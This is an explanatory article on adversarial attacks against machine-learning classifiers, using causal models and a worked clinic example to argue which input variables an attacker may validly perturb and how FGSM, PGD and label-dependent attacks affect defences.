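# Valid adversarial attacks under a causal model, and how FGSM and PGD behave when only some inputs may be perturbed

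## Adversarial inputs and causal graphs: what the reader needs

An adversarial attack changes an input at test time, without changing the trained model, so that the model errs. In 2004 researchers demonstrated such attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradient optimisation to produce them for other models, including neural networks, and the changes to images were often too small for a person to see. In its taxonomy, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks on the training process.

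Much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns images, but many deployed models use tabular data, with columns such as income, age, a laboratory value or a sensor reading. These inputs often cause one another or the outcome the model predicts. Some changes to a row therefore also change the correct answer, and others could not occur alone because altering one column would alter another. If an attack relies on either kind of change, the "error" it produces may not be a real error. A causal model can identify both kinds. To follow the argument, the reader needs the definitions used for the standard attack and for the causal graph.

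### Attacks within a budget

The usual definition comes from work on images. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, state it as follows. Take a classifier f and an input x whose true label is y. An adversarial example is an input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the budget, the largest change the attack may make. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so the attack may change every input by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ0 "norm" is the number of inputs that differ. Typical budgets for images are small. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet (*VanillaBench*, 2026). On the usual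 scale of 0 to 255, each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image can therefore change by at most 8.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in a permitted set.

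When the permitted set consists of every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the attack is norm-bounded and may change every input variable. Mądry and colleagues describe the set as formalising "the manipulative power of the adversary", and for images they choose one meant to capture what people perceive as similar. The mathematics also allows sets other than a ball around x, and a causal restriction on attacks is one such choice. The formulation also covers models that predict a number, in which case L is the squared error and the attacker drives the prediction away from the true value.

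Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker can raise a linear model's prediction the most by moving each input by the full ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if its weight is negative. The prediction then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large when a model has thousands of inputs, even if each weight is tiny. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, presents this calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

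Neural networks have no such closed formula, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM and PGD, the methods compared in later sections, both do this. Attackers need white-box access to compute the gradient directly, which NIST defines as full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers have this access, but evaluators grant it to test the model against the worst case.

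Robust accuracy is the share of test cases a model still gets right under a stated attack, so the figure depends on the attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) starts from an ideal version, the fraction of test images for which no change within the budget fools the network. Testing every allowed change is impossible, so in practice one runs strong attacks and measures the fraction of images the network still classifies correctly. This fraction is an upper bound on the ideal figure, since a better attack might fool the network on more images. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, partly to keep the gap between the two figures small.

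Inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack count against robust accuracy, but some studies compute an attack's success rate only over inputs that the model originally got right. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy and success rate add up to one only if the attack starts from correctly classified inputs. When the model predicts a number, a prediction can be counted as correct only once a tolerance has been set. The alternative is to report the size of the error.

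### The assumption behind the norm

The condition f(x′) ≠ y compares the new prediction with the old label, so it identifies a mistake only if the old label is still correct for the new input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explicitly states the assumption that no change of size at most ε alters the true label.

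They then broke it using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. By changing 20 pixels, they turned a 3 into something people read as a 5. They also tested a model that was mathematically certified to keep its original label on 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). On images they altered by hand within that bound, the model agreed with human labellers 12% of the time, which is about chance. The certificate was sound, but the model kept the original label on images where that label was no longer right.

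A budget of 0.4 is very large, but the problem seems to persist to some extent at ordinary budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. People also failed to classify many of the attacked images that this network got wrong.

Small distances are harder to interpret in tables than in images, where they are at least a rough proxy for "looks the same". Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which the attacker switches employment status from "employed" to "unemployed". This changes only one entry, the smallest possible change in ℓ0, but it makes the applicant a worse risk, so a lender's model that then rejects the application has not made a mistake.

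Fixing this with a better distance is hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with the true labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The information about which changes matter therefore has to come from another source. For tabular data, one candidate is knowledge of how the variables came to have their values.

### Structural causal models

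A structural causal model is a graph together with a set of equations, in which each variable is computed from its direct causes and its own noise:

xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of xᵢ, uᵢ).

The symbol := marks an assignment in which the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we cannot rearrange the equation as in ordinary algebra. The noise terms uᵢ are independent of one another and stand for everything the model leaves out. In the graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. We generate a case by drawing the noise terms and then working through the equations from causes to effects.

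An intervention sets or shifts a variable from outside while leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting xᵢ to v is usually written do(xᵢ = v). Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. A high thermometer reading is good evidence that the room is warm, but not if someone produced it by holding the thermometer over a candle.

Modularity is the assumption that intervening on one variable leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) illustrates it with a garden hose. Turning the hose on wets the ground but doesn't affect how rain wets the ground. Variables further down the graph may still take new values after an intervention, because their unchanged equations receive a different input. Without modularity, a causal graph would be of little use for judging attacks, since changing one variable might also change the equation for any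 other.

Relative to a target y, a parent is a direct cause of y, a child is a direct effect of y, and a co-parent is another direct cause of one of those effects. Together they form the Markov blanket of y. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, whose example the rest of this section adapts, prove that the blanket carries everything the inputs have to tell about y:

p(y | all inputs) = p(y | Markov blanket of y).

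The proof starts by writing the joint probability of all variables as a product with one factor per variable, the probability of that variable given its parents. The probability of y given the inputs is this product divided by its sum (or integral) over all values of y. Any factor that does not contain y appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the factor for y itself, which involves its parents, and the factors for the children of y, which involve the children and their other parents.

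By this result, a model trained only to predict y well will use y's parents, children and co-parents to the extent that each improves its predictions, without favouring causes over effects.

### A running example

Suppose a clinic wants to estimate how severe a patient's illness is. It knows the patient's exposure to the substance that causes the illness, the reading from an instrument that responds to severity, and the instrument's offset, which is how much that device reads too high or too low. All quantities are deviations from their averages, so they can be negative.

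| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Relation to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | exposure | x1 = u1 | parent |
| y | severity | y = a·x1 + u_y | target |
| x2 | reading | x2 = b·x3 + c·y + u2 | child |
| x3 | instrument offset | x3 = u3 | co-parent |

The equations come from Cai and colleagues, and the clinic is an illustration. Here a = b = c = 1, and every noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. The model must predict y from x1, x2 and x3.

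There are two routes to the answer. Exposure gives one estimate, because y = x1 + u_y: guessing that severity equals exposure leaves an error of variance 1. The instrument gives another. Subtract the known offset from the reading and what remains is x2 − x3 = y + u2, which is severity plus an independent error, also of variance 1. Two equally good estimates with independent errors deserve equal weight, so the best linear predictor is their average:

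ŷ = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·(x2 − x3) = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x3.

We can check this by substituting the equations into y − ŷ, which gives an error of 0.5·u_y − 0.5·u2. A linear predictor has the smallest possible mean squared error exactly when its error is uncorrelated with every input. Exposure and offset contain neither noise term, so they are uncorrelated with the error. The reading contains both in equal amounts, so their contributions to its correlation with the error cancel. The error has variance 0.5, half the error variance when predicting from exposure alone. If the noise is Gaussian, as in the original, no non-linear model can improve on this.

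For other settings, write σ_y² and σ_2² for the variances of u_y and u2, and let D = σ_2² + c²·σ_y². Cai and colleagues derive the weights

- exposure: a·σ_2² / D
- reading: c·σ_y² / D
- offset: −b·c·σ_y² / D

A noisier instrument shifts weight towards exposure. How widely exposure or offset varies from patient to patient makes no difference, since neither variance appears.

The offset has a negative weight because the model uses it to correct the reading, even though it is independent of severity and useless as a predictor on its own. If a device reads 1 too high, a reading of 3 points to a severity of 2, so the model has to subtract the 1. Without the offset, the best predictor becomes ⅔·x1 + ⅓·x2, with an error variance of ⅔. The reading gets less weight because the model can no longer correct it. Once the reading is known, severity and offset are no longer independent, and a higher offset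 implies a lower severity.

Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. But normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to adjust the measurement. They warn that a large weight on an input does not show that the input is associated with the target, and this applies here too.

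Suppose a patient has exposure 2, the instrument has offset 1, and the noise in both severity and the reading is zero. Severity is then 2 and the reading is 3. The model predicts 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2, which is correct. A norm-bounded attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 raises exposure to 3, raises the reading to 4 and lowers the offset to 0. The prediction rises to 3.5, an error of 1.5 relative to the original severity of 2. Each of the three changes contributes 0.5 to that error.

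Those contributions are interchangeable under the norm, but they have different causal roles in the graph. Exposure produces the illness, the illness produces the reading, and the offset belongs to the device. Which of the three inputs may an attacker change if the attack is to expose a fault in the model?

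## Which variables an attacker may change

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed defining a valid attack by which variables the attacker intervenes on, whereas the usual definition limits the size of the change. Under their rule, someone attacking the clinic's model may change the reading and the offset but not the exposure.

### The definition

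Zhang and colleagues begin with data such as images, where the model receives one complex input X. Three groups of causes produce X: the target Y, the causes M that someone can manipulate in the application at hand, and the remaining causes Z. For a handwritten digit, Y is the digit, M includes rotating or shifting the image, and Z includes the writer's style. A valid perturbation is an intervention on M, and the new M, together with the original Y and Z, produces the altered image.

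M may depend on Y in ordinary data. For example, if a hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable machine that produces darker images, illness influences brightness. Brightness can still belong to M, because an attacker who sets it directly overrides that influence without changing how ill the patient is. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a later image classifier that keeps the same three groups, and it treats adversarial perturbations as M, though Zhang and colleagues warn that gradient-based perturbations may not qualify.

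With tabular data, the model takes many variables as separate inputs, and some of them may be causes of Y. In this setting, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change only the children and co-parents of Y, so as to leave intact both Y and the mechanism by which Y produces its children. Cai and colleagues later adopted the same restriction.

Changing a child may seem to break that mechanism. If an attacker sets the reading to 5 for every patient, the reading no longer depends on severity at all. But suppose the attacker shifts the reading instead. We can then add a tampering term m to its equation:

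x2 := x3 + y + u2 + m.

Normally m = 0, and the attacker sets it to 1. Severity still affects the reading as before. Like M in the image case, m is a manipulable cause of the reading. For a single patient the difference disappears, because any new reading equals the old one plus some m.

### The argument for the rule

The reasoning has three premises:

1. An attack exposes an error only if the true answer stays the same.
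2. Changing the target or one of its causes can alter the true answer.
3. An attacker can change only what is within reach.

A valid attack therefore intervenes only on variables that the attacker can reach and that are neither the target nor among its causes.

For this to work, changes to the other variables must not change the true answer. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, prove this, under the name causal irrelevance, for any variable with no directed path to y. Setting such a variable leaves y at exactly the value it had. The proof works by replacing each parent in the equation for y with that parent's own equation until only noise terms remain. For the clinic, this gives y = u1 + u_y, which contains neither the reading nor the offset, so changing them cannot change severity. The result holds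 for each individual patient, not just on average, as an attack requires.

Changing one of the target's ancestors can change the target, so it is not enough to leave only the target alone. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tabular prediction, creates artificial tables from causal graphs and intervenes on randomly chosen variables. It never intervenes on the label, but the label can still change because some of the interventions are on its ancestors. In the clinic example, the norm-bounded attacker raised exposure from 2 to 3. If the patient's exposure had really risen by 1, severity would also have risen to 3. The prediction of 3.5 would then be wrong by 0.5, and the remaining 1 of the apparent error of 1.5 would come from the change in the patient's severity.

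Zhang and colleagues exclude Y because changing it changes the correct label. They exclude Z for a reason unrelated to the label, which is that an attacker cannot change variables such as genetic causes. A 3 in another person's handwriting is still a 3, so an attack could change the writing style if preserving the label were the only condition. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues state only that condition, describing valid attacks as interventions on causal factors other than the target and its ancestors. This shorter definition allows changes to writing style, which their longer definition excludes.

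Which definition to use depends on the purpose of the test. A model that misreads a 3 in unfamiliar handwriting has made a mistake, whether or not anyone can exploit it, so a test for faults only needs to require that changes to the input preserve the true label. Estimating the damage a particular attacker could do also requires knowing which variables that attacker can change. The causal graph doesn't include this information, because an arrow from A to B represents A's effect on B, not who can change A.

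Researchers on algorithmic recourse, who study how people can reverse unfavourable decisions, face the same problem. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) separates immutable variables such as race from actionable ones such as a bank balance, and puts credit scores in between, because they change over time but their owner cannot set them directly. An evaluator could draw up a similar list for an attacker. Writing R for the inputs within reach and An(y) for the target with all its ancestors, the admissible variables are

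S = R ∖ An(y),

that is, everything in R that is not in An(y). If the evaluator has no particular attacker in mind, R can contain every input.

### Role by role

Adding four variables to the clinic example shows how the rule applies to other positions in a graph. A patient's job determines exposure, and a badge worn at work darkens with exposure. Age worsens the illness and also affects the instrument's reading. Software converts the reading into a triage code. The last two columns of the table compare the rule for tabular data with the version in Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. Both columns assume that the attacker can reach every variable.

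| Role | Example | Can changing it alter y? | Allowed if only children and co-parents may change? | Allowed if all but the target and its ancestors may change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | exposure | yes | no | no |
| More distant ancestor | job | yes, through exposure | no | no |
| Child | reading | no | yes | yes |
| Co-parent | instrument offset | no | yes | yes |
| Co-parent that is also an ancestor | age | yes | yes, read literally | no |
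| Descendant of a child | triage code | no | no | yes |
| Effect of a parent that bypasses y | exposure badge | no | no | yes |

The two versions of the rule treat age, the triage code and the badge differently. The ancestor version is clearly right about age. Age is a co-parent because it affects the reading, but changing it can also change severity, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

A similar problem arises in medical imaging. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, tested classifiers for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on altered chest X-rays. They generated 16 versions of each image, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and kept the original diagnosis as the label. In their graph, age, sex and effusion are among the causes of the image. But if age also raises the risk of effusion, the same patient at a different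 age might have a different diagnosis. They balanced their main test sets to make disease equally common in each age group, which removes the correlation between age and disease but not any causal effect.

Their test is still defensible if we describe the intervention as changing how old the chest looks, rather than the patient's actual age. The image generator changes age and holds effusion fixed, so the diagnosis stays the same and the label is correct by construction. In a test across two hospital datasets, their baseline classifier's decision flipped on 14.3% of the altered images on average. Each flip shows that the classifier is sensitive to a change that did not affect the diagnosis. Some of the flips could still be correct as predictions of what would happen to real patients at other ages.

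Holding variables fixed also matters for distant ancestors. A new job affects severity only through exposure, so if exposure stays at its old value, severity does too. The result of Malinsky and colleagues also covers this case, because the only path from job to severity is blocked when exposure is held fixed. Excluding every ancestor is therefore stricter than necessary when the attack fixes everything in between. It is the safer choice when the attacker changes someone's actual job and exposure and severity can change as a result.

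The triage code and the badge lie outside the Markov blanket as long as the clinic records every variable in the graph. An ideal predictor that has the reading and the exposure does not use the code or the badge, so altering them cannot change its prediction. A model trained on limited data may still give them some weight. If someone edits the triage code and the prediction changes, the model has made a mistake, because severity has not changed. The wider version is therefore better for testing trained models.

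If some variables are missing from the data, even an ideal predictor may use inputs that are not parents, children or co-parents of the target. For example, a clinic without exposure records can predict better by using the badge. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) gives the general result that, when there are hidden variables, the Markov blanket also includes variables that share a hidden common cause with the target, and some variables connected to those.

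Whether an attacker may change an input can depend on a single arrow between that input and another. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses loans as an example. Income helps determine whether an applicant repays, while education predicts repayment only because socioeconomic background influences both. In that graph, education is admissible because it is not an ancestor of repayment. If a plausible arrow is added from education to income, education becomes an ancestor of repayment, and an attacker may no longer change it.

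### Reported and true values

An applicant's real income affects both their ability to repay a loan and the income they report on the application form, but the reported figure has no effect on repayment. Reporting a false figure therefore leaves real income unchanged. Reported income plays the same causal role as the exposure badge, so an attacker may falsify it but may not change real income.

A column called "income" could contain an applicant's real income or the income they stated. Cai and colleagues motivate their method with a credit model whose attacker changes income. If this is real income and it affects creditworthiness, their own rule excludes the attack, but if it is stated income, the attack is valid. The employment status in Dyrmishi and colleagues' loan example is also ambiguous. Ticking "unemployed" by mistake does not make the applicant a worse risk, as losing a job would,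 so a lender's model that rejects the application for that reason makes an error.

In *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025) build a statistical method on this difference. They study Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients. Insurers can report diagnoses that patients do not have, a practice called upcoding, which by one estimate has led to $50 billion in overpayments. Because a false code does not affect what happens to the patient later, as a real diagnosis does, false codes shrink the average difference in later outcomes between patients with and without the code.

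Their estimator measures this shrinkage against data from a setting where nobody has a reason to misreport. Suppose a condition adds $10,000 to later costs for every patient who has it, but patients with the code for it cost only $8,000 more than those without the code. If everyone with the condition has the code, and other causes of cost are accounted for, then (10,000 − 8,000)/10,000 = 20% of the codes are false. Both this calculation and the case for allowing falsified records as attacks assume that falsifying a record doesn't change the effects of the true condition.

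Models nearly always receive records, so an attacker who can edit the table could falsify any column, including exposure, without changing the facts themselves. If we treat every column as a report, no input is an ancestor of the target, and the causal rule excludes nothing. The ban on changing parents matters only where a column stands for the fact itself, or where the attacker cannot alter the record without changing the fact, for example because a lender gets income figures directly from a tax authority. The evaluator must therefore establish what each column measures and how its values reach the model before deciding which columns belong in S.

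### Feedback and small changes to a cause

Some symptoms worsen the illness that causes them. *Insomnia and Inflammation Conspire to Heighten Depression Risk* reports that nearly all patients have insomnia symptoms during an episode of depression, and that insomnia roughly doubles the risk of later developing major depression. Hou, Wei and colleagues (2026) review 105 genetic studies in *Mendelian randomization studies on the causal relationship between insomnia and disease* and call insomnia a robust risk factor for anxiety and depressive disorders. If depression and insomnia cause each other, the graph contains a loop, which the definition of a structural causal model used so far does not allow.

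Giving each variable a date removes the loop between depression and insomnia. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) describes one way to read equations with loops, in which each variable's value at time t + 1 depends on the values at time t. Present depression causes present insomnia, which contributes to depression next year. An attacker may therefore change present insomnia if the model diagnoses present depression, because insomnia is then an effect, but not if the model forecasts next year's depression, because insomnia is then a cause. A false answer on a sleep questionnaire would be admissible in both cases.

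Another way to handle loops is to model the state in which the system settles. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) explains that such models do not describe how the system gets there. In these models, insomnia and depression are ancestors of each other, so insomnia is never admissible. For attacks on a single record, the dated version is more useful, because diagnoses and attacks both happen at particular times.

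Knowing when each variable occurs does not establish whether there is a causal arrow back to the disease. In *Prospective Pathways Among Rumination, Depression, and Insomnia in Youth*, depression predicted insomnia a year later. The evidence that insomnia predicted later depression was weak and not statistically significant when caregivers reported the insomnia (p = 0.072), and there was no such evidence when the young people reported their own sleep difficulties (p = 0.846). It therefore remains an open empirical question whether insomnia is admissible for a model that forecasts depression in this group.

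Another objection is that the rule excludes small changes to a parent even when the true answer stays the same. Suppose the clinic only wants to know whether severity is above 2.5. The patient has exposure 2 and severity 2, so the answer is no. Raising exposure by 0.2 raises severity to 2.2, and the answer is still no. If a classifier now predicts yes, an evaluator who follows the rule will miss the error. The objection is weaker when the model predicts severity as a number, because any change in exposure then changes the true value.

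Changes to several causes can also cancel out. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, write the effect of an action a on the true score, in a linear model, as

Δy = G_yᵀ a,

where G_y lists the total effect of each variable on y. Every action with Δy = 0 preserves the true score. This includes all changes to variables with no path to y, but also combinations such as a little more exposure with just enough of a protective treatment to compensate.

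Excluding the causes of y is therefore sufficient to preserve the label but not necessary. To allow some changes to causes, an evaluator needs to know the equation for y or at least something about its shape. Góis and colleagues call a set of causal inputs ambiguous if hidden factors could make the outcome either positive or negative. Outside the ambiguous region, hidden factors cannot change the outcome, so a change that stays within the certainly positive region keeps it positive. An evaluator who knew these regions could safely let an attacker make such changes to causes. The rule of Zhang and colleagues requires only the graph, which is usually easier to establish than an equation, but it misses some real errors.

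### Gaming and improvement

Research on strategic classification deals with a similar distinction. Someone who knows how a lender or employer scores applications has a reason to change whatever raises the score. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which introduced the formal model, calls this gaming when the methods are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. The early models assumed that such changes never affect the outcome the decision-maker cares about.

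Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, dropped that assumption and defined the terms causally: gaming changes the prediction but not the target, whereas improvement changes both. Their example is a software company that favours applicants with open-source contributions. Contributing more is improvement if it makes applicants better programmers, but gaming if skill leads people to contribute and contributing doesn't improve their skill.

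A gaming move in this sense preserves the label, as a valid attack must. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, give an example from doctoral admissions. Studying mathematics raises both research ability and scores on the GRE, a standardised entrance test, while practising test questions may raise only the score.

Advisers who want to help people improve need the opposite rule. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) considers a hospital that admits visitors according to their predicted risk of Covid infection. Cough drops can change a visitor's symptoms, and so the prediction, but not whether the visitor is infected. König and colleagues therefore recommend only actions on causes of the target, such as vaccination, and these causes are the variables that a valid attack must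 not change.

The two distinctions don't match completely. Formally, Miller and colleagues say that a decision rule encourages improvement if the average value of the target rises once people have responded to the rule, and gaming otherwise. A response that lowers people's true ability would therefore count as gaming, but it could not be a valid attack, because it changes the correct answer.

The cost of each action also matters in their framework. In one of their examples, x causes y and y causes z, and the decision-maker scores people only on z. These could be study, skill and a test result. A person gains from a higher z but incurs a cost of ½aᵀCa for changing x and z by the amounts in a. With 1.25 on the diagonal of the cost matrix C and −0.75 elsewhere, changing both together costs less than changing them separately, and the best response raises x by 0.75 and z by 1.25. Skill then rises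 by 0.75, even though only the test result is scored. Whether people game a rule or improve under it therefore depends on their costs as well as on the inputs it uses. An evaluator who specifies S in advance avoids this complication, because the attacker then cannot change x.

Falsified records are harder to classify as gaming or improvement. The 2015 definition of gaming excludes dishonest methods, and Zapzalka and colleagues separate misreporting from genuine changes, which they divide into gaming and improvement. For testing a model, an honest change to an effect of the target and a false record are equally good attacks, as long as the target itself does not change. Calling an attack valid also does not make it morally right or wrong. König and colleagues point out that gaming may be justified when the predictor does something morally questionable.

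Both fields also require knowing which variables cause which. Miller and colleagues prove that designing decision rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal graph. In the hiring example, data on past applicants may not reveal the causal direction. If skill and contributions have a linear relationship with Gaussian noise, a graph with either direction fits the data equally well. An evaluator with only those data could not tell whether inflating the contributions column is a valid attack or changes the right answer.

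*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects that the domain knowledge needed to divide features into causal and non-causal is often unavailable, and proposes a model without a fixed division. In that model, which changes count as manipulation depends on the classifier. This suits studies of how people respond to one lender's rule, but it is awkward for comparing the robustness of several classifiers, because each would face a different set of permitted attacks.

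## Attacks computed from the true label and from the model

FGSM and PGD use the true label and the model's weights to choose new values for the variables in S. Zhang and colleagues point out that this fits badly with their definition of a valid attack, under which setting the manipulation M from outside removes its dependence on the target Y. A gradient attack makes M depend on Y again, because the attacker uses Y to choose M. Zhang and colleagues therefore write that FGSM and PGD on images are "not guaranteed to be valid attacks", since this dependence risks changing the true class. They add that the design of deep CAMA, the classifier they built around their definition, excludes gradient attacks, and they leave manipulations that depend on the class to future work.

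This objection conflates two worries. Such an attack might change the true answer, or it might defeat a defence built for manipulations independent of Y. Restricting the attack to admissible variables removes only the first worry.

### Interventions that follow a policy

Suppose an attacker of the clinic's model may change the reading by up to 1 and wants to increase the squared error. The gradient of that error with respect to the reading has the same sign as ŷ − y, so the attacker raises the reading if the prediction is too high and lowers it if the prediction is too low.

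For example, two patients might both have exposure 2, offset 0 and no noise in the reading. The first has severity 3, which gives a reading of 3 and a prediction of 2.5. The attacker lowers this reading to 2. The second has severity 1, which gives a reading of 1 and a prediction of 1.5. The attacker raises this reading to 2. The two records are then identical, and the model predicts 2 for both. The attacker used each patient's severity to choose the change, but the attack did not alter the severities, which are still 3 and 1.

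An intervention that sets a variable according to the values of other variables follows a policy. Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, writes it as do(X = g(Z)), where g is the rule that turns Z into a value for X. His formula for the effect of a policy relies on the equality

P(z | do(X = g(Z))) = P(z).

Acting on X cannot affect Z, because Z cannot be a descendant of X. If Z is severity and X is the reading, tampering with the reading does not change the distribution of severity, even if the attacker uses severity to decide how to tamper. Each patient's severity also stays the same, by the result of Malinsky and colleagues.

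*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the wider family of interventions that includes policies. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with a new one. The intervention is hard if the new equation is a constant and conditional if it is a function of other variables. A stochastic intervention adds fresh randomness. PGD often starts from a random point, which makes it a stochastic policy.

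The condition on Z rules out the same reasoning for causes of the target. Pearl notes that an action can invalidate its own preconditions, and that representing such an action requires a graph with time-indexed variables. This happens when an attacker uses a patient's severity label to compute a change in exposure and then raises the patient's real exposure, which makes that label false.

A label-dependent attack on S thus preserves the label for the same reason as any other attack on S. Cai and colleagues choose their interventions to fool the model "with y preserved", which is enough for their purpose of finding real errors, but a defender needs more.

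### What happens to a defence

Suppose the clinic expects tampering and models it as adding 1 to the reading or subtracting 1 with equal probability, regardless of severity. This doubles the reading's error variance to 2, so the best linear predictor gives more weight to exposure and becomes ⅔·x1 + ⅓·(x2 − x3). With Gaussian noise, the mean squared errors are as follows.

| Predictor | No tampering | Coin-toss tampering | Gradient attack on the reading |
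|---|---|---|---|
| Original: ½·x1 + ½·(x2 − x3) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| Defended: ⅔·x1 + ⅓·(x2 − x3) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.06 |

Both kinds of tampering move the reading by exactly 1. The coin toss makes some errors larger and others smaller, whereas the gradient attack enlarges every error. The defence still helps against the gradient attack, but a clinic that relied on the defence's assumption would expect an error of 0.67 and get 1.06.

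Deep CAMA has a guarantee of the same kind. For changes to co-parents, Zhang and colleagues use Bayes' rule. Write a for exposure, x for the reading and c for the instrument. The probability of severity y is then

p(y | a, x, c) = p(y | a)·p(x | y, c) / ∫ p(y′ | a)·p(x | y′, c) dy′.

The probability of the instrument, p(c), appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. They conclude that a model that has learned p(x | y, c) perfectly is perfectly robust to changes in c. But if the attacker chooses the instrument based on severity, the factor becomes p(c | y, a), which varies with severity and no longer cancels.

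For example, a broken instrument may always show zero. A model that accounts for the fault ignores the reading and predicts severity from exposure alone. If the clinic hands out instruments at random, the resulting errors average zero. If an attacker gives the broken one only to patients whose severity is at least 1 higher than the model predicts from their exposure, the model underestimates every one of them by at least 1, even though its formula is correct for random assignment.

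Other defences make the same assumption. A hard intervention on a variable makes it statistically independent of its parents, and *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) trains a model's internal representations to reflect that independence. An attacker who looks at the label to set one of its children creates a new dependence between the two, which the training does not cover.

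This dependence can even raise the model's accuracy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an image classifier on FGSM examples from ImageNet and then attacked it with FGSM. The classifier got 76.6% of the clean images right, but 88.7% of the attacked ones when each pixel could change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They call this label leaking. A one-step attack computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the model can learn to predict the label from the perturbation.

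According to Kurakin and colleagues, label leaking disappears with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied, and with attacks that do not use the true label. They recommend using the model's predicted label instead. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking even without true labels. It attributes the effect to one-step adversarial training, after which a step along the gradient can lower the loss. Either way, accuracy that rises under attack is a sign that the test is defective.

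M still depends on Y when the attack uses the predicted label, because the prediction depends on the inputs and some of those are effects of Y. When the model classifies the original input correctly, the predicted and true labels are the same, so FGSM makes the same change with either. An attacker can therefore produce a label-dependent perturbation without being given the true label.

### A graph that includes the attacker

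Instead of excluding gradient attacks, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, put the attacker's calculation into the graph. Content C and style S are independent causes of the natural image X, and content also causes the label Y. (S here means style, not the set of admissible variables.) The perturbation E has its own equation:

E := M(X, Y, θ, U_E).

In this equation, M is the attacker's procedure, θ is the model's weights, and U_E covers anything else, such as PGD's random start. The natural image and the perturbation produce the altered image.

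Setting E to zero gives ordinary data. Replacing the procedure M is a soft intervention and gives other distributions. If the new procedure searches a permitted set for the perturbation with the highest loss, the result is what Zhang, Gong and colleagues call the adversarial distribution. It has the subscript θ because it depends on the model. For example, the attack on the clinic's original predictor pushes the reading in the direction of u2 − u_y, while the attack on the defended predictor pushes it in the direction of u2 − 2u_y, so the two attacks move some patients' readings in opposite directions. Testing a new model on attacks computed for an old one would therefore understate the new model's error.

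The arrows into E in the graph also distinguish different kinds of attack. Without the arrow from θ, the attack does not use the model's weights. Without the arrow from X, the attack must use the same perturbation for all images. Without the arrows from Y and θ, the attack is a fixed kind of transformation of the image, which is closer to what deep CAMA assumes.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues use the graph to explain why models are vulnerable. Style and label are independent overall but become dependent once the image is known, just as offset and severity do once the reading is known. A network can use this association, and an attacker can then produce images in which the association is different. Their defence trains the network on freshly computed attacks and adds a term for the association between style and label. Without this addition, the defence reduces to the adversarial training of Mądry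 and colleagues. That older method therefore already allows for perturbations that depend on the label and the weights.

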